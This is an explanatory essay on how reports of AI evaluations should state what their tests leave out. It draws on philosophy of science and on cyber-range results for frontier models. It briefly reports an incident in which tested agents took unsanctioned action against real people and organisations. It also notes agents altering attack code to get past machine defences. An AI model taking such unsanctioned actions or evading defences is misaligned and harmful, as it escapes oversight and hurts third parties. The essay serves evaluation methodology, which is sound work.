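# How to state what a narrow model or test of an AI system leaves out

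## What a narrow model or test leaves open

Researchers study AI systems mainly by building theories of why a system behaves as it does and by running evaluations, which test what a system does when given a task. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write verse, summarise a contract and look for flaws in computer code, and no single theory or test covers all of that. Anyone who publishes a theory or a test result therefore has to deal with the behaviour it leaves out. A careless sentence about that behaviour can persuade readers that it never occurs.

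A narrow model is a theory or description that covers only some of the behaviours or causes of its target, the system or behaviour it is about. (AI developers also call the systems themselves models; a narrow model is a theory about such a system.) Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a chatbot so often agrees with its users. During training, people rated the chatbot's answers, and people like to hear that they are right, so the training rewarded agreement. That explanation may well be correct, but it covers only one behaviour and one cause. It leaves open whether the chatbot can write a computer virus, or whether something else also makes it agreeable.

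An evaluation suite is a set of tasks with fixed conditions and a scoring rule. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced AI systems, has one for hacking skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the suite has 96 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest could be attempted by a data analyst, and the hardest require ten or more years of cybersecurity experience. The AI system works on the tasks as an agent that can run commands and use software tools, and AISI counts how often it succeeds. The tasks exercise skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and web exploitation. The scope of a suite or theory is the set of behaviours, capabilities and conditions that it tests or represents. This suite's scope consists of the skills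 its tasks exercise and the conditions AISI imposes. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the tasks cover only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks.

### Capability, propensity, elicitation and proxies

Most tests of this kind measure capability, meaning what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it suitably, rather than propensity, meaning what it tends to do. If every task in a test tells an agent to break into a server, the results can't show whether it would do so unasked. Capability tests sometimes produce evidence about propensity by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that during a routine capability test in July 2026, some of AISI's agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then resumed most testing around the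 start of October with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Its results from before and after the pause may therefore come from different conditions.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's capabilities through prompting, tools, further training or more computation. Testers who do little of it will tend to see less than the system can do. AISI compared open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. It did no elicitation specific to the open models and warned that its figures probably understate their capabilities slightly.

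A proxy task stands in for the real activity that testers are concerned about. The standard proxy for hacking is the "capture the flag" challenge, in which an agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server and scores if it finds a particular string of text there, the flag. Grading is easy because software only has to compare two strings. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) lists what this proxy leaves out. Most challenges run only on Linux servers. The network is at best a handful of machines that can all reach each other, with few false leads. Challenges with good defensive monitoring, the tools that companies use to spot intruders, are very hard to find. Ghanem thought that an agent's ability to avoid such monitoring was probably the first thing he would want to check.

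### Four statuses

A theory or report can give a behaviour one of four statuses. The sample sentences below are invented, and are about an agent that hides its activity from the people who watch a network.

A model or test can leave a behaviour out entirely, as in a test with this description: "Our tasks cover reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography." Nobody was watching the network in those tasks, so the results don't show what the agent would do if it had someone to hide from.

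An author may assume a behaviour is absent to make a problem simpler, as in "We treat the agent as making no effort to conceal itself." The author may know that agents do conceal themselves. Philosophers of science call this idealisation, and they call simply leaving the behaviour out abstraction.

A behaviour is "tested and not observed" when it had an opportunity to appear and the testers did not see it, as in "In 20 runs on a monitored network, we saw no attempt at concealment." This is some evidence against the behaviour, but how much depends on whether the testers would have noticed an attempt.

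The behaviour is bounded when the evidence sets a limit on how common it is or how far it goes. For example, twenty runs without concealment support the statement "With 95% confidence, the agent attempts concealment in fewer than 14% of runs like these", provided that the runs are independent and the testers missed nothing. Evidence can also set a lower bound, since a single confirmed case of concealment shows that the agent is capable of at least that much.

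A press officer could shorten the list of tasks, the simplifying assumption or the 20 clean runs to "the agent does not conceal itself", which is a stronger claim than any of the originals. The bounded sentence is harder to shorten this way because it includes a number for how much concealment the evidence still allows.

Each status applies to a statement about a particular model or test, so the same behaviour can have different statuses in different studies. For example, one laboratory may leave concealment out of its study of an agent while another tests the same agent for it. The four statuses also do not rank behaviours by likelihood, so a behaviour that nobody has represented may be rare or may happen every day.

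### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

AISI's work on one AI system shows how the statuses apply in practice. AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out an attack over many steps and several machines, to get closer to real attacks than capture-the-flag tasks allow. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven earlier models, covers two of these ranges. One, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and the attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The other, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, a computer that runs physical machinery. On both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network.

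The earlier models did not get far. On The Last Ones, with the same limit on computation for each, the average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The best single run reached step 22. That sounds like two thirds of the job, but AISI put it at about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack, so a count of steps can flatter a model considerably. (AISI's later posts give 20 hours for the same range.)

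Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its test results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model was the first to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. It did not finish Cooling Tower. AISI drew several different kinds of conclusions from these runs.

| Behaviour | What AISI reported in April 2026 | Status |
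|---|---|---|
| Attacking small, weakly defended company networks from the inside | The model is "at least capable" of it | Bounded from below |
| Attacking well-defended systems | AISI "cannot say for sure" | Not represented |
| Gaining the first foothold in a network | The ranges start after this point | Not represented |
| Finishing Cooling Tower | The model did not do it | Tested and not observed |
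| Attacking industrial equipment | The model got stuck on ordinary IT sections | Not represented in the results, or barely |

The words "at least" mark the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Three completed attacks are enough to show that it can complete one under the conditions of the range. The seven incomplete attempts are evidence of how reliably it does so, and they don't lower the bound. AISI also expected better results with more computation, which is another reason to treat the finding as a minimum.

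The row on well-defended systems covers a question that AISI left open, rather than an assumption it made. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model received no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI would have been assuming that defenders were absent only if one of its claims depended on their absence, and none did. It restricted its conclusion to weakly defended networks and listed the missing defenders as a reason why its ranges are easier than real networks. A bank that read "3 in 10" as its own chance of a break-in would be assuming that it had no such defenses.

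The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range AISI built to study attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck on sections made up of ordinary office IT, so the runs yielded little evidence about the range's industrial steps. AISI cautioned that the result does not necessarily show weakness at industrial attacks. Finding the status of a behaviour therefore requires knowing which parts of the test the system reached, as well as how the test was designed. Even a stall at a known step can be ambiguous. When an open-weight model stopped partway through The Last Ones in a later test, AISI could not tell from the step counts alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

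In a news article on the April results, Quinn presented a gap in the testing as a weakness of the model. Quinn wrote that Mythos Preview "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains", but in AISI's simulated corporate attack chain, it got further than any earlier model. In the same article, Quinn accurately reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

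### A newer checkpoint and stronger defences

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The April and May results concern different checkpoints of Mythos Preview, so the May result does not prove the April one wrong. The newer checkpoint can complete all of Cooling Tower, including the industrial steps, which is a lower bound on what that checkpoint can do. The April checkpoint might have succeeded with more attempts or better elicitation, or it might have lacked something that the newer one had gained. Runs on the newer checkpoint cannot settle which explanation is right, so for the April checkpoint, finishing the range remains tested but not observed. The May result does undermine any statement about "Mythos Preview" in general. A claim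 in April that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have been false within weeks, because the name had come to cover a second version. AISI drew a similar lesson, that later iterations of one model can change estimates of what the most advanced systems can do.

In May, AISI listed the question of defended networks among those its evidence could not answer. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber evaluations include active defenders. Several results have since answered parts of the question, though on different systems and with different kinds of defence.

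The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab built a set of open ranges with defences on the individual machines. The lab's *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) reported that agents could alter their attack code to get past those defences, but were far from reliable over a whole attack and left warning signs when under defensive pressure. AISI then tried several models on a copy of its own cloud research platform, with the same detection systems that protect the live one. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how an agent with an ordinary researcher's access chained five steps together to reach other users' data. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event, while a more advanced monitoring system correctly identified some of it. This is a single case, and detection was not the exercise's main subject.

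In September the security testing company Irregular assessed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That sentence is well worded because it covers only what the testers saw. Three months later the same model broke into a network that AISI also calls hardened, in every run that finished. The two findings are compatible, since Irregular and AISI used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed threshold. But AISI's result contradicts the broader claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot break into hardened systems, which a reader might have taken from Irregular's sentence.

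AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section of a fictional company. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models are capable of, not what a member of the public could get the released versions to do. They also don't answer the April question about Mythos Preview, because they concern other models.

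AISI designed the Zero Energy range so that agents would start outside the protected part of the network and have to break in. A configuration error instead let them reach internal services from the start, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans a new version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Until AISI runs that version, the results don't show whether the agents can break in from outside.

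Zero Energy was only partly defended. Its machines ran automated endpoint protection, software that looks for and blocks malicious activity on each computer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) noted that there was no security operations centre, the team that watches a company's network around the clock, and that neither people nor AI systems responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, acknowledged this limit in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He wrote that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Help Net Security reported that he still thought the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British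 company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds there.

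## Leaving a feature out, assuming it is zero, and approximating

A researcher who reports only that GPT-6 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range has left out security teams. If the researcher then uses the success rate from the range to predict how many banks the model could break into, they have assumed that security teams make no difference. Philosophers of science have studied this difference between abstraction (leaving a feature out) and idealisation (assuming something false about it) for decades, mostly with examples from physics, biology and economics.

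### Silence and deliberate falsehood

Martin Jones, in *Idealization and Abstraction* (2005), held that abstracting means saying nothing about a feature, while idealising means saying something false about it. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, makes nearly the same distinction. Abstraction leaves things out but still gives a literally true description, while idealisation, for simplicity, treats a thing as having features it clearly lacks. Abstraction is unavoidable because every description leaves something out, but idealisation is optional, since a cautious scientist could try to say only what she believes to be literally true.

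A single study can leave out some features and idealise others. Godfrey-Smith's example is the simplest mathematical model of natural selection, in which a biologist follows how common each version of one gene becomes in a population. The biologist leaves out the rest of the organism, and the description that remains can still be true. But the biologist also assumes that the population is infinitely large and that no gene mutates, which is almost certainly false of any real population. Similarly, a researcher studying an AI coding agent might record whether its code works, leave out how long the code is, and assume that the checks for working code contain no mistakes, knowing that some do. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole study is abstract or idealised, because the answer can differ from one feature to the next.

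Godfrey-Smith warns that whether people leave features out (abstraction) or pretend that they are absent (idealisation), they may find the simpler description so useful that they wrongly conclude there is nothing more to the system.

Arnon Levy kept the core of this account but thought it tied abstraction too closely to truth. He treats abstraction as a matter of degree. As Stuart and Kozlov (2024) explain in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, Levy counts one description as more abstract than another if it gives less information about the same target, so "mammal" is more abstract than "Red-tailed Chipmunk". On this view, even a false description can be more or less abstract. For example, "The agent attacked a company network" is more abstract than "The agent attacked a company network of 20 machines from the inside", even if the network was a simulation that belonged to no company.

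Levy also separates idealisation from error. Jones had allowed that someone could idealise without meaning to, whereas Levy ties idealisation to what the author knows and intends. *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki 2019) takes the same position. People withdraw an error when they discover it is false. People who idealise know from the start that their assumption is false, so if they give it up, they do so for some other reason. Before AISI found the configuration error in Zero Energy, anyone who wrote that the agents had to break in from outside was making an error. In a report, authors can therefore warn readers about their idealisations, but can't list errors they don't know about.

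### Approximations and stand-ins

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) proposed different definitions of these words. An approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealisation is another system, real or imaginary, whose properties also describe the target inexactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with a pendulum on a wall. Saying that its period is roughly two seconds is an approximation. Calculating the period by imagining a weight with no size on a string with no mass uses an idealisation, because the imagined pendulum is a different system that nobody could build.

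This report follows Jones and Godfrey-Smith in using "idealisation" to mean a false description of the target, such as "this pendulum's string has no mass". Norton instead uses the word for the imaginary pendulum, of which that sentence may be true. Godfrey-Smith thinks the difference is small in practice, because an idealised description can be read either as false of the real system or as true of an imaginary one. Norton thinks it matters because physicists sometimes define a system by taking a quantity to its limit, for example by letting the number of particles grow to infinity. The resulting system can have unexpected or even inconsistent properties. The mathematics may then give a good approximation even though no sensible system can stand in for the real one.

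His distinction is useful for AI tests because many of them involve a second system. The Last Ones, for example, stands in for a company's real network. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps accurately describes what happened on the range. It becomes inexact when someone applies it to a real company, and nobody can tell from the number how large the error would be. An author can state an approximation's error alongside the value, as in "two seconds, give or take a tenth", but with an idealisation someone has to work out separately how much difference the false assumption makes.

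### Three readings of "there is no air resistance"

Economists have long argued about idealisation, largely because of a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman. Critics had objected that economic theory assumes firms try to maximise their profits, when real firms do not. Friedman replied that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are, and he compared profit maximisation to the vacuum that physicists assume when they study falling bodies. Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, answered that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption, and that his claim was false of all three. The sentence "there is no air resistance" can express any of these types.

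Suppose a physicist drops an object and ignores the air. The object's calculated speed after *t* seconds is *v* = *gt*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so after two seconds it is 19.6 metres per second. In air, drag slows the object, and for most everyday objects the drag grows roughly with the square of the speed. With drag included, the equation is d*v*/d*t* = *g* − *kv*², where *k* equals *g* divided by the square of the object's top falling speed. An iron cannonball with a top falling speed of about 150 metres per second would reach 19.5 metres per second after two seconds, so ignoring the air causes an error of less than one per cent. A feather with a top falling speed of one metre per second would be falling at one metre per second, and *v* = *gt* would overstate its speed almost twentyfold.

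If the physicist means "there is no air resistance" as a negligibility assumption, she is claiming that the air makes too little difference to matter. This is true of the cannonball if its speed is needed to within one per cent, but not to within a tenth of a per cent. It is false of the feather for almost any purpose.

She may instead mean it as a domain assumption, a statement of where her theory applies. She then claims only that *v* = *gt* holds where there is no air, as in a vacuum chamber. A feather drifting across a room is not a counterexample, because her claim does not cover falls through air.

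Or the assumption may be heuristic, a way to keep the first calculation simple. In that case she has not said how much the air matters or where her result holds.

Mäki refines this scheme. Unlike Martin Jones, he thinks it is a mistake to treat the bare sentence "there is no air resistance" as an assertion about the world, because nobody who writes it believes it or wants a reader to believe it. The author instead asserts one of the claims that go with it, and those claims can be true. Mäki also widens the domain reading, which he calls applicability, so that the theory applies where air is absent or where its effect is negligible. It then covers the cannonball as well as the vacuum chamber. He divides the heuristic reading in two. An author may ignore the air because the full equation is harder to solve (tractability), or because a later version of the model will include it (an early step).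 Only in the second case does the author promise further work.

The right reading also depends on what the author is using the model for. Mäki discusses a nineteenth-century model by Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who imagined farms around a single town on a flat plain with uniform soil and no navigable rivers. Land near the town is expensive but transport from it is cheap, and farmers who balance the two costs arrange their land use in rings. An economist can use the model to show the effect of distance from a market on its own. An economist can also use the perfect rings as a benchmark and explain how real farmland departs from them by the rivers and hills that Thünen assumed away. An economist who does this can't be claiming that rivers are negligible, since rivers are part of the explanation.

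### "The user sends a single message"

The same readings apply to tests of AI systems. Suppose that a laboratory wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous help. Testers send it 1,000 harmful requests, each in a new conversation, and it complies with 20 of them, or 2%. Real users can argue with a refusal, rephrase the request or build up to it over an hour. The laboratory's report includes the sentence "The user sends a single message." (The example and its figures are invented.)

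As a description of the test, the sentence is true, and the laboratory has merely left longer conversations out. As a description of the people who use the chatbot, it is false and the laboratory knows it, so it is an idealisation. If the laboratory does mean it as a statement about users, it could be making any of these claims:

| Reading | What the laboratory claims | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
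| Negligibility | Follow-up messages change the 2% rate by too little to matter | Make the same requests in longer conversations and compare the rates |
| Domain, or applicability | The 2% rate holds for services that accept one message per conversation | Find out whether a given service accepts a second message |
| Heuristic, as an early step | Single messages come first, and tests of longer conversations will follow | See whether the laboratory has run those tests |

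To defend the claim that an omitted feature is negligible, the laboratory has to say how large a change would matter. A company that wants the chatbot to comply with fewer than 5% of requests can ignore the difference longer conversations make if the rate in them is 2.5%, but not if it is 9%. The laboratory should also test omitted features in combination, because follow-up messages and uploaded documents might each add little to the rate but together add a lot.

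Checking the domain claim requires no new experiment on the chatbot. A company that uses it to sort incoming emails, one at a time, may well be inside the domain. A public chat service is outside it, so the laboratory has told the service nothing about the service's rate. Mäki's wider version would also include a service where so few people send a second message that the overall rate barely changes.

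In *Don't Blame the Idealizations* (2013), Nicholaos Jones (not Martin Jones) defends a view close to the domain reading. He argues that idealising conditions help to determine what a scientific hypothesis covers, so they are never to blame when the hypothesis turns out to be false. He acknowledges the worry that this could make hypotheses trivially true, since an author could exclude every awkward case. He also shows how easily writers omit these limits. One introductory textbook presents the ideal gas law as valid for any pressure and temperature, while a more advanced one restricts it, for real gases, to roughly atmospheric pressure or below and to temperatures near room temperature. Similarly, a reader who sees "2%" without the words "single message" can't tell that the figure applies only to single messages.

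If single messages are only an early step, the laboratory has made no claim about longer conversations, and no result from them could prove it wrong. Single messages are easier to test because testers can send exactly the same text to every chatbot, whereas in a longer conversation each new message depends on the last reply. That would justify starting with them even if the laboratory never planned a second study. But a company that needs to know about longer conversations can't learn that from this test.

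Musgrave suspected that an assumption can change type under criticism without anyone noticing. The laboratory might begin by claiming that follow-up messages hardly matter. When an outside tester finds a 9% rate in longer conversations, the laboratory replies that its figure applied only to single-message services. When the tester points out that nobody runs such a service, the laboratory replies that single messages were a first step. The laboratory has printed the same figure and the same sentence throughout, but the figure now supports a much weaker claim.

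Restricting a claim to a narrower domain also makes it harder to test. Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, quotes Musgrave's conclusion that a theory with more unrealistic domain assumptions is less testable "and hence less significant", which reverses Friedman's dictum. If every service accepts more than one message, companies can't compare the 2% with their own experience.

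### An equation with no term for air

In mathematics, it is harder to tell whether an author has left a feature out or assumed that it is zero. The equation d*v*/d*t* = *g* contains no symbol for air. A physicist could arrive at it without ever thinking about air, or by setting *k* to zero in the fuller equation. Steffen Ducheyne, whose definitions Nicholaos Jones quotes in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?* (2008), says that we abstract from a property when we don't include it in the model, and idealise it when we also put something different in its place. We can't tell from d*v*/d*t* = *g* alone whether the physicist only abstracted from the air or also idealised it by putting a zero in its place.

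The equation gives the right speed for the feather only in a vacuum. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks that simply omitting things is quite difficult in mathematics. A theorist who wants an equation without friction usually has to imagine that friction is absent, even if she says she has only left it out.

He does give the Price equation as an example that involves no such pretence. Biologists use it to divide the change in a population over one generation into its components. They don't have to assume an infinite population, and they enter the organisms' actual reproduction rates for that generation. The equation can therefore be a literally true record of what happened, at least for organisms that reproduce asexually. But to forecast later generations, biologists have to add assumptions about how future organisms will reproduce.

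The laboratory's figure of 20 in 1,000 is also a record of what happened. Suppose a safety team at a public chat service expects 5,000 harmful requests next month, applies the 2% rate and concludes that the chatbot will give dangerous help about 100 times. By doing this multiplication, the team assumes that follow-up messages make no difference, although it never says so.

Mäki notes that openly stated idealisations are relatively transparent compared with the huge number of things that modellers leave out without mentioning. A reader who sees "we assume that users send a single message" can object to that assumption, but if the report gives only the estimate of 100, the reader has to reconstruct the calculation to discover that an assumption was made.

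### Whether the distinction depends on a purpose

A broader objection comes from political philosophy. John Rawls worked out his principles of justice for an imagined society in which, among other things, everyone complies with them. Charles Mills criticised this kind of "ideal theory" for ignoring the oppression that real societies contain. But he didn't want to give up abstraction, because he thought general theoretical statements require it. His position therefore depends on telling abstraction from idealisation, and Leif Hancox-Li replied that there is no general way to do this.

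According to Hancox-Li, we can separate abstraction from idealisation only if we decide in advance that a harmless omission counts as abstraction and a distorting one, such as leaving out an important cause, counts as idealisation. In *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, Sánchez-Dorado (2025) adds that whether an omission is harmless depends on what the model is for and on what scientists believe to be important when they start.

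The single-message test fits this description. Leaving out follow-up messages does no harm to the company that sorts emails, but it could badly mislead the public chat service. Martin Jones and Godfrey-Smith don't define abstraction as harmless omission. If they did, the same omission would be an abstraction for one company and an idealisation for the other. An author can leave out something very important without saying anything false, as the laboratory does when it reports 20 successes in 1,000 single-message trials and omits what the chat service most needs to know. Hancox-Li's objection does apply to anyone who hopes to classify a text without looking at how people use it, since the laboratory's figure was a plain record until the safety team based a forecast on it.

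Sánchez-Dorado also objects that scientists who abstract do much more than leave things out. Her example is Marie Tharp, an oceanographer who mapped the floor of the Atlantic with her colleague Bruce Heezen in the 1950s. Tharp left out the water. To depict mountains that nobody had seen, she drew shadows on them as if they stood in sunlight. She also exaggerated heights by a factor of 40 relative to widths, because otherwise the ridge along the ocean floor would have looked nearly flat. Ships had measured the depth only along their own routes, so Tharp and her colleagues made what they called "educated guesses" about the areas in between. Her maps showed a rift valley along the ridge, and they later became central to the case that continents move.

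Sánchez-Dorado concludes that omission and distortion are hard to separate in practice. She cites Collin Rice, who holds that leaving out some features almost always distorts others. Tharp's map supports her, since leaving out the water meant drawing something in its place. Still, leaving out the water differs from drawing a mountain where no ship had taken a measurement. Readers know the Atlantic has water, but they could easily take a guessed mountain for a measured one.

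She also objects to the idea that scientists leave out only what they already know to be irrelevant. Tharp learned which features of the sea floor mattered by making the maps. People who test a new AI system are often in a similar position. They can list what they left out but may not yet know whether it matters, so they would be claiming more than they know if they wrote "we omitted irrelevant details".

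The distinction is still useful despite these objections if we apply it to particular claims rather than to whole models or texts. An author has assumed a feature away, rather than left it out, if the claim would have to change should the feature turn out to matter. For example, "The chatbot complied with 20 of 1,000 single-message requests" would remain true whatever happens in longer conversations, but "The service will give dangerous help about 100 times next month" might not.

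We can ask the same question about Tharp's map. She placed a large white legend at the bottom, partly to cover an area for which she had almost no measurements. Later measurements could have shown that a mountain she had drawn between two ships' routes wasn't there, but they couldn't have shown that she was wrong about the sea floor beneath the legend, because she had drawn nothing there.

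## Idealised models in physics that held and that failed

Physicists have had a long time to check some of their simplifications, and for the five models below we know how large the error was and how people discovered it. Galileo said he was leaving out air resistance and explained where it would matter. Lord Kelvin also attached a warning to his estimate of the Earth's age, but it was about the wrong thing, and even the top of his range was too low by a factor of eleven.

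### Falling bodies and smooth slopes

In *Dialogues Concerning Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo Galilei left out friction and air to show that a falling body gains speed in proportion to the time it has been falling, so the distance it covers grows with the square of the time. He made the same omissions to show that a ball thrown horizontally follows a parabola.

In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo stated the conditions for leaving out friction. His character Sagredo accepts that a ball reaches the same speed at the bottom of any slope of a given height, provided that nothing else resists it, the slopes are hard and smooth, and the ball is perfectly round. To come close to these conditions, Galileo cut a groove in a board about 12 cubits (roughly 6 metres) long, lined it with polished parchment and rolled a bronze ball down it. He timed each run by weighing the water that flowed from a vessel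 through a thin pipe. The ball covered a quarter of the length in half the time it took to cover the whole, and in a hundred repetitions he always found that the distances were proportional to the squares of the times.

Galileo also left out the effect of the ball's spin, which he didn't mention and probably didn't know about. A solid ball rolling down a slope has to spin as well as move forward, so it gains speed at only about five sevenths of the rate of a block sliding without friction. This didn't affect his result, because he only compared the times with one another, and the spin slows every run by the same factor. If he had used the slope to calculate the acceleration of a freely falling body, his answer would have been almost 30% too low.

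Galileo couldn't remove the air, so he compared how objects fall in thicker and thinner substances. In mercury, according to *Two New Sciences*, gold sinks while every other metal floats. In water, a marble egg sinks a hundred times faster than a hen's egg. In air, a gold ball would land less than four finger-breadths ahead of a copper one after a fall of 100 cubits. The differences shrink as the substance gets thinner, and Galileo concluded that in a vacuum all bodies would very probably fall at the same speed. The astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the Moon in 1971, and they landed together.

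In Galileo's dialogue, Simplicio objects that air must distort a projectile's parabolic path. Salviati grants that conclusions "proved in the abstract will be different when applied in the concrete". Air resistance depends on a projectile's shape, weight and speed in too many ways to describe exactly, so he proposes to prove the theorems without it and then apply them "with such limitations as experience will teach". Galileo accepts the parabola for dense, round projectiles from slings and for arrows from crossbows, but not for musket balls and cannonballs fired with a full charge, whose speed he calls "supernatural". He also defends the simplification that gravity pulls in the same direction everywhere along the path, because the longest cannon shot covers four miles, while the centre of the Earth is thousands of miles away.

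This is about as much as we could ask of an author, but Galileo's figures understate the error. He claimed that a lead ball and an oak ball of the same size, dropped from 150 or 200 cubits, would be separated by less than a hundredth of the distance fallen. For balls 10 centimetres across, with drag proportional to the square of the speed, we calculate that the oak ball would trail by about a tenth of that distance. He also claimed that a 100-pound iron ball would beat a one-pound ball by two finger-breadths over 100 cubits, but the same calculation gives between half a metre and a metre, depending on which cubit he meant. Both errors are still small compared with Aristotle's, whose rule would have put the one-pound ball 99 cubits behind.

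Galileo was right to exclude firearms, although he admitted he had not done the experiment he proposed as proof, which was to fire a gun at the ground from a great height and see how flat the bullet became. In 1742 the English engineer Benjamin Robins published measurements of musket balls leaving the barrel at around 520 metres per second. A ball fired at that speed could travel 27 kilometres on a parabola, but real musket balls went about 1.6 kilometres at most.

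### The pendulum

Galileo gave no such warning about the pendulum. He thought that a pendulum of a given length takes the same time for every swing, however wide. In *Two New Sciences* he describes hanging two equal lead balls on threads four or five yards long. One is pulled aside by 80 degrees or more, and the other by no more than four or five degrees. He claims that two people counting the swings would reach tens and even hundreds without differing "by a single vibration, not even by a fraction of one".

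A pendulum's wide swings take longer than its narrow ones. Gravity pulls the ball back along its arc with a force proportional to sin φ, where φ is the ball's angle from the vertical. If the force were proportional to φ, the period (the time for one complete swing) would be the same for every width. For small angles, sin φ and φ are nearly equal, but sin φ is approximately φ − φ³/6, so the pull on a wide swing is weaker than a force proportional to φ, and the ball takes longer to return.

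A few lines of algebra, published on Trinity College, Cambridge's website about its clock, give the size of the effect. If the ball swings out to a maximum angle of θ radians and its motion is close to a sine wave, φ = θ sin ω*t*, the φ³ term contains the cube of a sine. That cube includes a sine wave of the same frequency with three quarters of the amplitude, so the correction reduces ω² by a fraction (1/6) × (3/4) × θ², which is θ²/8. The period varies as 1/ω, so it grows by half that fraction, to 1 + θ²/16 times the period of a very small swing.

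| Greatest angle from the vertical | Extra time per swing, from θ²/16 | Extra time per swing, calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10° | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 30° | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 80° | 12% | 14% |

At 80 degrees the correction is itself inaccurate. Galileo mentions that the wide arcs shrink as the ball swings, from 160 degrees to 150 and then 140. Two people counting carefully should have noticed the wide pendulum falling behind. It would be about three quarters of a swing behind by the time it came to rest if the arcs kept shrinking that fast, and further behind if they shrank more slowly, as is likely for a lead ball on a long thread.

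Galileo used the equal counts as evidence about air resistance. The ball on the wide arc moves many times faster than the ball on the narrow arc. He reasoned that if air slowed fast motion disproportionately, the wide swings would take longer. Since they seemed not to, he concluded that he could ignore the air for fast projectiles as well as slow ones. But wide swings do take longer, for a reason unrelated to air, and drag on a fast ball grows with the square of its speed. His mistake about the pendulum therefore made it seem safer to ignore air resistance than it was.

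Dead Reckonings' *The (Not So) Simple Pendulum* (2007) credits Marin Mersenne, a French scholar of Galileo's time, with discovering that a pendulum's period depends on the width of its swing. In 1659 the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens proved that the period would be the same for every width if the pendulum followed a cycloid, the curve traced by a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, as Museo Galileo's *Isochronism of the pendulum* explains. Huygens hung his pendulum on silk threads between two curved metal cheeks. On a wide swing the threads wrapped around the cheeks, which shortened the pendulum just enough to keep its period constant.

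Huygens needed this precision because he was building clocks. A pendulum that always swings to 10 degrees is slow by 0.19%, or nearly three minutes a day, but a clockmaker can fix that once by shortening the rod. Changes in the swing are harder to correct. If friction reduces the swing from 10 degrees to 9, the clock gains about 31 seconds a day. Someone who counts a few dozen small swings by eye would never see the difference.

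### The ideal gas

The ideal gas law, *pV* = *RT* for one mole of gas, relates the pressure *p*, the volume *V* and the absolute temperature *T* through a constant *R*. In 1857 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius explained it by treating a gas as tiny particles in rapid motion, whose impacts on the walls produce the pressure. He stated that the law holds exactly only if the molecules take up a vanishingly small part of the space and the forces between them have a vanishingly small influence on their motion. Real molecules have a size and attract one another, so the law is only approximate for real gases.

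Johannes van der Waals, a Dutch physicist, put both features back in his 1873 doctoral thesis. Dove gives his equation as (*p* + *a*/*V*²)(*V* − *b*) = *RT*. The constant *b* accounts for the space that each molecule keeps the others out of, which leaves them only *V* − *b* to move in and raises the pressure. The term *a*/*V*² accounts for attraction. The rest of the gas pulls back on molecules near the wall, so they strike it less hard, which lowers the pressure. The pull on each molecule and the number of molecules near the wall are both proportional to density, so the reduction in pressure is proportional to density squared.

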